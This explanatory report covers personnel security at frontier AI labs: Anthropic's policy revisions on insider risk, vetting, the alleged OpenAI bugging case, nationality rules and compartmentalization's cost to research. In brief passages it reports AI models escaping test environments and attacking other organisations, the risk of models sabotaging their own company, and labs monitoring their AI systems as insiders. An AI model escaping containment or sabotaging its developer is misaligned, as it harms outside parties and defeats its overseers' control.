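# Personnel security and compartmentalization at frontier AI labs, and their effect on researchers' work

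## What is personnel security at an AI lab, and what have the labs promised?

Personnel security is the set of measures an organisation takes to reduce the risk from people with legitimate access to its systems, offices or information. Governments and defence contractors have long practised it. It now matters at frontier AI labs, which train the most capable AI models, because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold files and knowledge that foreign states, criminals and competitors would like to have.

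An insider is anyone with authorized access. Insider threat is the risk that an insider steals, leaks or sabotages, whether by choice, under pressure or by mistake. It includes both a spy employed by the lab and an engineer who uploads a file to the wrong place.

Labs are protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, which people can reveal in conversation or carry out of the lab in their memory.

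Labs publish little detail about their controls because detail helps attackers. One of the longer public records is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk from the company's models. Anthropic has revised it many times since September 2023.

### The measures

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, finances and foreign ties, before hiring or again during employment. It can catch an applicant with an invented past, or one whose debts would give a foreign intelligence service a hold over them. It is weak against someone who had a clean record when hired and changed later, and it doesn't prevent mistakes. Surprisingly, two of Anthropic's public lists of security measures don't mention background checks. The first, in the security appendix to version 1.0 of the RSP, promised staff training and an insider risk programme that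 ties access to job roles (Anthropic, 2023). The second gives the measures that Anthropic planned in October 2024, and is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Both lists are summaries, so the company may well vet its staff without having promised to do so there.

Need-to-know access means that people see only the information their own tasks require. Anthropic's 2024 plans apply this rule through several clearance levels, a data classification scheme, and separate permissions for each role. The rule limits how much any one insider can take and how much an outsider gains by stealing one employee's login, but it does not protect information from the people whose work requires it.

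Labs can require two people to agree before anyone gets the most sensitive access. Under the same plans, Anthropic would remove standing high-privilege access to model weights. An employee who needed access would give a justification, confirm it on a physical authentication device and get approval, and would receive the smallest workable set of permissions for a limited time. A second person would also have to review changes to production code. Requiring a second person is a strong defence against a lone thief, but it fails if two people collude, if the approver clicks through requests without reading them, or if someone with a good reason for access misuses it.

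Logging and monitoring detect misuse more than they prevent it. Anthropic planned to collect its main security logs in one place, run automated detection on access to weights and other valuable material, and plant honeypots (bait such as fake model weights that no honest employee has reason to open). An alarm may still come after someone has taken the file. Logs also look the same whether an employee reads documents they are cleared to read to do their job or to take the ideas elsewhere.

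Device and office controls mostly protect against outsiders who try to exploit honest staff. The 2024 plans would let only approved software run on work machines, restrict devices that lack critical updates, and buy hardware directly from vetted manufacturers. Security staff would sweep offices for intruders and surveillance equipment. An employee could still bypass most of these controls by photographing a screen with a personal phone.

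### Weights and algorithmic secrets

All of these measures do more to protect weights than to protect ideas, and the reason has large consequences for researchers.

Many people at a lab need to run a model, question it or train it further, but few need a copy of the file that contains its weights. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic stated that at its higher security level, staff should use managed interfaces to access weights, with no direct downloads. The 2024 plans added a promise of research tools that work without direct access. If the tools are good, researchers lose only some time to approvals. They can still discuss results with anyone at the lab, and in principle with people outside it. The restrictions are harder on researchers who study a model's internal workings than on those who test its answers, because studying the internals requires closer access.

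An algorithmic secret may be only one sentence long, such as that a certain training method works or that a promising one failed. An employee can take it to a competitor without copying anything, so a lab has to limit who hears it. This leads to compartmentalization, which means dividing the lab's work into parts so that access to one part gives no access to the others (OpenAI reportedly uses a form called information tenting). It also leads to publication review, in which staff need internal approval before releasing a paper or talk, and to limits on what staff may tell outside evaluators, organisations such as METR that test a lab's models or investigate incidents. Researchers depend on talking to each other to find errors and avoid repeating work, so these restrictions affect research in a way that securing a server does not.

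The two assets overlap somewhat. Training code and hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose for a training run) are also stored in files. A lab can lock those files, but people will still remember what they read in them. Stolen weights also reveal a good deal about how the lab built the model. Still, it matters a great deal which of the two assets a lab means when it promises "security".

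### RAND's security levels

The scale that labs and policymakers commonly use comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. It has five security levels, and each describes the attackers that a lab could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
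- SL4: the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, which in practice means capable states.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

The scale therefore first addresses insiders at SL3. Above that level, a lab must assume that a state may recruit or coerce one of its employees, so it can no longer rely on ordinary trust in colleagues. The SL5 recommendations include completely isolated networks for training and research. The scale concerns the security of model weights, so a lab could in theory score well on it while its training methods leaked freely.

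Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. The recommended levels range from about SL2 for some dangerous capabilities to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. A recommendation of SL3 or higher covers insider threats by definition, but it doesn't specify which personnel measures the company would use. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls for models rated "High" in a dangerous capability, and describes those controls by type rather than by RAND level.

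Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. The ASL-3 Security Standard is the level of protection for model weights that Anthropic tied to certain dangerous capabilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Over time, the standard came to cover fewer insiders than SL3.

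### What Anthropic promised, 2023 to 2025

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic promised to limit access to its existing models' weights to people whose jobs required it and to set up a programme for detecting insider threats. For the next level, ASL-3, it promised security that would make non-state attackers unlikely to succeed in stealing weights and allow states to succeed only at significant expense. The insider threat programme would require several people to agree to sensitive actions, employees would know that the company monitored their interactions with weights, and a dedicated team would test defences against insiders.

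Version 1.0 also covered algorithmic secrets. Anthropic committed to limiting access to training techniques and hyperparameters to those who needed to know them, to avoid the spread of dangerous models. It acknowledged that full compartmentalization of its code was still a goal. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level.

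In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), Anthropic replaced many of the specific controls with outcomes that its safeguards had to achieve. For security, the outcome was strong protection against most attempts to steal model weights. The ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, does not include the need-to-know rule for training techniques. The rule remained in the October 2024 plans, but Anthropic labelled those non-binding. No Anthropic model had yet needed ASL-3 protection, so the clearest promise to compartmentalize research knowledge was removed from the binding text before it applied to any model.

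Version 2.1 still covered most insiders. The attackers in scope included "internal employees", criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded states that target it specifically, for example by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. In a footnote, it said it would mitigate "most insider risk" but not the risk from highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic expected the whole standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to do security or related work.

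Then came version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, in which Anthropic rewrote the footnote. It now promised robust controls only against "basic" insider risk, and put both "sophisticated" and state-compromised insiders out of scope. The definitions matter more than the adjectives:

| Term in version 2.2 | Who it means | Covered by ASL-3? |
|---|---|---|
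| Basic insider risk | An insider with no access, lasting or temporary, to systems that process model weights | Yes |
| Sophisticated insider risk | An insider who has lasting access to those systems, or can request temporary access | No |
| State-compromised insider | Not defined | No |

"Sophisticated" here refers to a person's access, not their skill, so the standard excluded the employees best placed to take the weights. It also excluded people who could only request temporary access. Under the 2024 plans, such requests were to become the normal way to get access to the weights, so the excluded group may have been fairly large.

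Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog reprinted in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons danger behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. The few employees who could steal the model do not change the risk much. The other danger tied to ASL-3, from models that can do the work of a junior researcher, is mostly that the model itself commits sabotage inside the company, which does not require theft.

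The argument is reasonable, but it depends on theft by an employee being very unlikely, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. Anthropic did not estimate how likely such a theft is. The change withdrew the promise that the company's controls would work against such insiders, but it did not require the company to remove any control. Its timing drew attention because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard, in the same month (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

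### The dispute over cloud providers

The new footnote soon became central to an argument over whether Anthropic was keeping its word. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams but shipped Claude's weights to ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, he wrote, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, which would let a competent team extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its commitment.

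Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including cloud providers, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. By Habryka's account, Clinton later added in a brief message that the May 2025 update answered the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, likewise argued that the scenario was out of scope because version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders. He cited a definition of insider from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that includes people outside a company's staff who have authorized access. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve the theft.

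Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read "insider" that way. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had pictured 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights. He had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and was not sure why the footnote referred to *systems that process* weights. His understanding helped Habryka's case, because if the exclusion covers only people authorized to handle the weights, most of the cloud companies' staff and executives fall outside it and the promise about corporate espionage applies to them.

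Habryka seems to have the stronger argument about the wording. In version 2.2, the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and a separate clause requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard in a partner's environment. It is much harder to say whether Anthropic broke the promise, because that depends on whether a cloud company's team could get the weights out, and Clinton's reply contains nothing outsiders can check. Habryka did not think the practical danger was large. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He complained that outsiders can learn little about what the company will do from a policy whose central terms can be read this loosely.

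Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. He also concluded more broadly that the policy's level of detail was probably a mistake.

### From requirements to goals

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others kept developing, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It therefore split the policy into plans it expects to carry out regardless of competitors and recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone.

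The strictest language on insiders is in the recommendations, and it applies once AI can replace a lab's research staff or sharply speed up AI progress. Anthropic says a developer should then be able to argue that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require strong internal compartmentalization, controls or monitoring that apply to everyone up to the chief executive. It would also require protection against theft at roughly RAND's SL4. Version 2.2 had left out insiders with this much access. The recommendations cover them, but only as advice and at a higher level of capability.

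Security against states went through a similar change. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic had not yet written that standard in detail, and it had reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. From version 3.0 on, this level of protection is a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic describes its own work towards it in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it calls public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic still makes two firmer promises. It says it will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, and that if it has clear evidence of being well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument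 that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead.

Critics saw a broken promise, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. For personnel security, the loss is real but easy to overstate, because the earlier binding text had already dropped need-to-know rules for research knowledge and excluded the best-placed insiders.

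In the Roadmap as it stood on 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aimed to move towards an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027. It would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, a term that now includes the company's own AI systems. This monitoring is broader than any the earlier versions required. Anthropic also aimed to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

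A third project tested how extreme security would affect daily work. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company set out to build a small mock research environment with isolated networks and tight physical controls, and find out how much they would reduce productivity. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September, and said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and was running workloads in them to measure the effect on productivity, but it gave no figure for the loss. It had put the physical controls aside in favour of other work.

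The change that employees are most likely to notice came in version 3.4 of the policy, effective 8 July 2026, which narrowed access to Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these reports regularly to assess the dangers of its models and the protections in place. Until July, the policy required the company to share the full text with all staff who hold regular clearance. It now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to the rest. The company explained that some information is both important to its risk assessment and sensitive enough to justify "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as it grows. Under the same policy, employees who see the full text are supposed to raise concerns if the public version leaves out something that matters, so fewer people can now do this.

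## Who gets vetted, and what does vetting mean for a researcher's career?

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national. Prosecutors have described what he allegedly did, whom he allegedly talked to and when, so the case is useful for examining which vetting checks might have caught it.

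According to the criminal complaint, summarised by the US Department of Justice in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan started work at OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI determined that an encrypted audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, was placed in a meeting room on about 28 September. Office cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorised to join the meetings there. A team that specialises in finding surveillance equipment discovered the recorder during a sweep, according to Forlini (2026) in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*. On 5 October, after the device was gone, cameras filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag in another room containing his wallet, his identification and a second,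 similar recorder.

The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. It is not a charge of stealing trade secrets or of working for a foreign government. *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027. OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

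Prosecutors allege more than they have charged. They say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, many about possible trade secrets. The defence replies that prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, then on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors asked the court the next day to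 revoke the release, with a hearing set for 3 December. The public evidence that he made recordings looks much stronger than the evidence that he made them for anyone else.

### What a check could have shown

A standard pre-employment check on Alfozan would probably have reassured an employer. He had degrees from MIT (2016) and UC Berkeley (2025) and had worked at Meta for five years. His Saudi citizenship was no secret, though the FBI has not specified his US residency status.

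The foreign contacts are harder to judge. Prosecutors allege that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for an AI initiative in the kingdom. Some of these messages may predate his hiring, but a private employer can't read an applicant's WhatsApp messages. One message, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", came in May 2026, ten months after he joined. He allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting. He was also a venture partner at a Saudi venture capital firm. If he already held that role in July 2025, a question about outside business interests might have revealed it.

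None of this is misconduct. Plenty of researchers from abroad get job offers from their home countries, and a lab that rejected everyone with such an offer would lose many of its best candidates. At most, a check in July 2025 could have shown a tie worth asking about.

Repeating the check would have helped more. People with US security clearances must report certain foreign contacts and travel while they hold the clearance, and a lab could require staff to disclose outside roles and approaches from foreign governments. An employee could lie, but the lie would give the lab grounds to act before it had proof of theft.

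Alfozan's alleged behaviour inside the office was a better warning than anything in his background. According to the FBI, in late September he used a "productivity tool" to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and the locations of leadership meetings. Forlini presumes that the tool was internal to OpenAI, in which case the company could have logged the questions. Each question could be innocent, but together with his repeated appearances near a room whose meetings he had no authority to attend, they might have justified talking to him. He allegedly used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build and encrypt a recorder, which OpenAI's own monitoring would probably not have detected.

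The sweep found the device only about two days after it was installed. But if prosecutors are right about recordings from throughout September, someone had been recording at OpenAI for weeks before that, and the sweep would only have stopped further losses.

Forlini calls the 5 October visit a "continued breakdown in security", which may be too harsh. OpenAI says that between the discovery and the arrest it restricted Alfozan's access to systems and parts of the office, put him on leave, and agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. The published dates do not show whether those restrictions were in place by 5 October.

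Two older cases also involve people who allegedly misused their access after they were hired. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the US Department of Justice describes two Twitter employees who gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. In *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the department announced an indictment accusing the Google engineer Linwei Ding of taking AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies. These cases favour continued monitoring over a single check before hiring, but court records are a skewed sample because there is usually no trial or public record when a lab rejects a spy's job application.

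### What labs do now

Labs have begun to hire former counterintelligence staff. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports these details, summarizing a *Financial Times* investigation that relied partly on people familiar with the companies' plans.

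The same investigation describes physical barriers. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. At Meta, other employees cannot enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, so neither seniority nor a clean background check guarantees access.

Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. This adds to its earlier public lists of security measures, which did not mention background checks. The statement is still of little use to an applicant, because it does not specify which records the company examines, whether it repeats the checks or how to challenge a mistake. OpenAI was vaguer, telling the newspaper that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously.

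In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more such applications. It also warns that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

Checking identity documents, calling former employers and meeting candidates in person should catch many impostors, including North Korean IT workers like those US authorities have found in remote jobs under stolen names. These checks don't protect against pressure that starts after hiring.

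Private employers also have much less power to investigate applicants than the government does. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US company must get an applicant's written permission before buying a background report, and must give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Federal law stops most private employers from using lie detectors in hiring. California restricts credit checks but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets. A lab cannot search intelligence files on an applicant. It also cannot ask the government to clear its whole staff, because the government grants clearances only for work with classified information and, with few exceptions, only to citizens.

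### Nationality or individual risk?

The case for limiting jobs or projects by nationality starts with coercion. A government can pressure even a loyal researcher by threatening relatives who live under its control. China's National Intelligence Law also requires citizens to support state intelligence work. Nationality is easier to check and harder to hide than debts or private messages. A suspect with another country to go to may also be harder to prosecute. Ali Alzabarah, one of the two Twitter employees, left for Saudi Arabia before US authorities could arrest him. Prosecutors similarly allege that Alfozan, who was arrested on 9 October, had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October.

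The opposing view is that labs should assess people individually. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that risk-based vetting would let US labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. This would mean checking for things such as undisclosed payments and continuing obligations to a foreign government, and considering the sensitivity of the job. An American with a secret foreign contract could then fail vetting that a Chinese citizen with no such ties could pass. The Twitter case supports this approach, since Abouammo was a US citizen and a ban on foreign nationals would have missed him.

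The quality of the check matters a great deal, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, half of them foreign nationals, and five of the 1,000 would pass secrets to another state, four of them foreign nationals. A ban on foreign nationals would remove those four, along with 496 people who would have done nothing wrong. Now suppose an individual check also catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would stop as many thieves, but would put about 50 innocent people under suspicion instead of excluding 496.

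That is a large improvement, but more than nine in ten people flagged are still innocent, so a flag should lead to an interview, not a dismissal. The advantage also shrinks if trained agents can pass the check easily. It might then catch only one of the five, which would strengthen the argument for nationality limits. No lab has published figures on how accurate its vetting is, so this part of the dispute rests mostly on judgement.

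The loss of talent from a ban is easier to estimate. In its *Global AI Talent Tracker* (2024), the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of top-tier AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. The sample came from authors at a leading conference, so the shares at frontier labs could be quite different. The tracker also counts foreigners with American first degrees as American, which understates how many people a citizenship rule would affect. Even so, a broad ban would remove a large part of the field's workforce in the United States, and some of those people would take their knowledge to competitors abroad.

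A third option is to focus less on who employees are and more on limiting what each of them can access. After Alfozan's arrest, researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, that AI companies need tighter controls on employee access to sensitive information. Such controls apply to citizens and foreigners alike and still work when vetting fails, but they slow everyone's research.

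### What the law allows

US law limits labs' choice between these options. The Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the employer may need a licence first. This "deemed export" rule exempts green card holders, refugees and people with asylum, and it covers only technology that the government controls, not everything a lab wants to keep secret.

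Anti-discrimination law limits vetting based on national origin or citizenship. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin in hiring, promotions and project assignments. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject or dismiss citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green card holders because of their citizenship status. Both laws make exceptions for certain government requirements.

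A lab that decided on its own to exclude everyone born in China would therefore probably break the law. It could instead ask every candidate for a sensitive post the same questions about foreign payments and obligations, and restrict access to controlled technology while it waits for an export licence. Visa holders are in the weakest position, because the citizenship rule does not protect them and does not cover project assignments. Broad nationality limits would need a government mandate, so their supporters mainly have to persuade the federal government rather than the labs.

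### What vetting costs the person

For most applicants with a simple history, a background check involves some paperwork and perhaps a few weeks of waiting. Applicants who have studied and worked in several countries usually wait longer, because foreign universities and employers take more time to confirm records. The delay matters more to researchers whose visas depend on having a job.

Deeper checks also intrude more on privacy. Questions about foreign contacts involve parents, spouses and friends who never applied to the lab, and with continued monitoring the questions continue after hiring. Former intelligence officers may be good at spotting recruitment by a foreign state, but their presence could also make researchers feel they have to explain ordinary calls home.

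Being excluded from a project may do more lasting damage to a researcher's career than a slow start. A researcher who cannot join the most important work has less to show at promotion time and less to describe to the next employer. They may never learn why they were excluded, because the right to see a purchased background report does not cover a security team's private judgement that someone is a risk.

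Suspicion based on origin can also drive people away without a formal ban. *Caught in the crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities around the end of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage. It found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. University scientists who feared prosecution were in a worse position than lab employees who face a background check, so the figures do not apply directly to labs, but they suggest that suspicion harms many people who are never accused.

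Harsh treatment can also make a lab less secure. An employee who receives a threat from a foreign government is best placed to warn the lab. If they are likely to lose their access, project or visa for reporting the threat, they have a strong reason to keep quiet.

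## Does compartmentalization slow research inside a lab?

Compartmentalization very probably slows research inside a lab, but no frontier lab appears to have published a measurement of the slowdown. Anthropic hasn't yet given a figure from its mock high-security environments. The evidence so far consists of complaints from OpenAI staff, some history from the Second World War, and reasoning about how researchers work.

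### How walls between teams could slow work

Colleagues catch many mistakes by chance. Someone hears about a strange result over lunch and recognises a bug they fixed last month. In a compartmentalized lab, the person who knows about the bug may not be cleared to hear about the result. Good ideas also spread less. The largest loss may be knowledge of failed experiments, because people often don't write them up. A team that can't ask around could spend weeks of expensive computing time on a method another team has already abandoned.

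Access requests add a more visible delay. A researcher who needs another team's data must explain why, wait for an approver, and ask again when the project changes. They also can't request data they don't know exists. Moving between teams is harder too, because a researcher can learn little about a closed project before joining it and can't tell the new team everything they learned on the old one.

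In a hypothetical lab where 60 researchers can all discuss their work with each other, there are 1,770 possible pairs of researchers (60 × 59 ÷ 2). Dividing them into six closed groups of ten leaves 45 pairs in each group, or 270 in total, about 85 percent fewer. If each group has its own project, one compromised researcher exposes one project instead of all six.

The lab would lose much less than 85 percent of its useful conversation, because most of those 1,770 pairs would never have had anything to discuss. A small team may also concentrate better with fewer meetings. The lab could connect every project to every other by letting one leader from each group talk freely to the other five leaders, which adds only 15 pairs. But each of the six leaders could then expose everything, and an idea would reach another group only if a leader noticed that it mattered there.

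### OpenAI's tents

The best-known example is OpenAI's information tenting, which the *Financial Times* described in July 2025. Only staff "read in" to a project may see its materials or talk about it. OpenAI used the system in 2024 while developing o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Only employees cleared for the project could discuss o1 in shared office spaces, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. The company also kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet.

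Access to information at OpenAI "got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). An all-or-nothing system is bad for both research and security, because an engineer who needs one detail of a project either goes without it or learns far more than the job requires, which need-to-know access is meant to prevent. The same person said that OpenAI later improved the system by giving more people access to the particular things they needed.

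SiliconANGLE reported that the tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, and City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* also mentioned frustrated teams. Neither gave a figure. Both drew on the same *Financial Times* article, which relied on unnamed people, so they count as one piece of evidence. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so the tent didn't prevent a major advance, though it may have delayed one.

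It is also unclear how much the tents protected. OpenAI tightened its security further after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI said the new measures were part of a broader investment and not a response to any one incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Restricting information between teams does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the answers the finished model gives its users.

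### The shared repository

Outside the tents, OpenAI seems to have been remarkably open internally. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation from November 2026 carried by AsiaOne, drew on five people familiar with the company's practices. It reported that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo), so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and on the messaging service Slack.

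Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that some OpenAI employees had been warning about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They told senior leaders and the board that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three of the report's sources also said that researchers' changes to internal testing tools had not always gone through regular security reviews.

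OpenAI disputes much of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code or any of its model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Both accounts can be true, since a repository without weights can still reveal a lot about how a company trains its models. The warnings don't establish that anyone stole anything this way.

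One source told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure. OpenAI said that 25 percent of its "product engineers" took part in a security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Both accounts probably describe the same effort.

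OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint that involved more than 250 people and took precedence over everything except critical business operations. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Security work can take a lot of engineering time, but the sprint is a poor guide to how much compartmentalization slows research, because much of the work was finding and fixing software flaws.

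### What AI agents change

The complexity of a large repository used to help protect it. A spy who could open every file might need weeks to work out which ones mattered, and would probably miss some. An AI agent can do that search much faster. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that coding agents are built to search code and understand how its parts fit together, so an attacker who takes over an agent, or the employee account behind it, gets those abilities. In July 2026, outside security researchers did reach OpenAI's monorepo through an employee's account, but they stopped without reading the source code.

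To hide one project's code from people who can read the rest of a GitHub repository, a lab has to move that code to a separate one. GitHub's read permissions apply to a whole repository, not to individual folders. The lab can require a colleague's approval before anyone changes the code, but that does not limit what people can read.

Agents can search documents as easily as code. Alfozan, the engineer in the bugging case, allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warns in *The Defender's Window* that AI makes forgotten permissions easier to find and exploit. He commits the company to "least privilege", which in effect applies the need-to-know rule to programs as well as people.

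A researcher's agent is most useful when it can read the whole codebase, because it can then reuse another team's tool or trace a bug into code that someone else wrote. If the lab splits the repository, the agent loses access to the same projects as the researcher. Heavy reliance on agents therefore increases both the security risk of an open repository and the productivity lost by restricting it.

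### Would a competing lab accept the delay?

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. Labs have incentives to act as he describes. A lab that slows down bears the consequences alone and may lose customers and investors within months, while theft by a foreign state may never be discovered. According to Reuters, openness also helps AI companies recruit and encourages creative work.

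Some of OpenAI's conduct fits his view. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation published in The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations.

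The case for accepting some delay is that a lead is worth little if others can steal it. A rival with a good source inside the lab could learn what worked without paying for the failed experiments, and so stay close behind at a fraction of the cost, however fast the lab moved. City AM warns that a leak of OpenAI's weights, architecture or training data could be a business disaster.

Both arguments are sound, but speed helps against a competitor that does its own research, while secrecy helps against one that steals. A lab under pressure will probably worry more about the competitor whose product launches it can see, which is a reason to expect too little security if each company decides alone.

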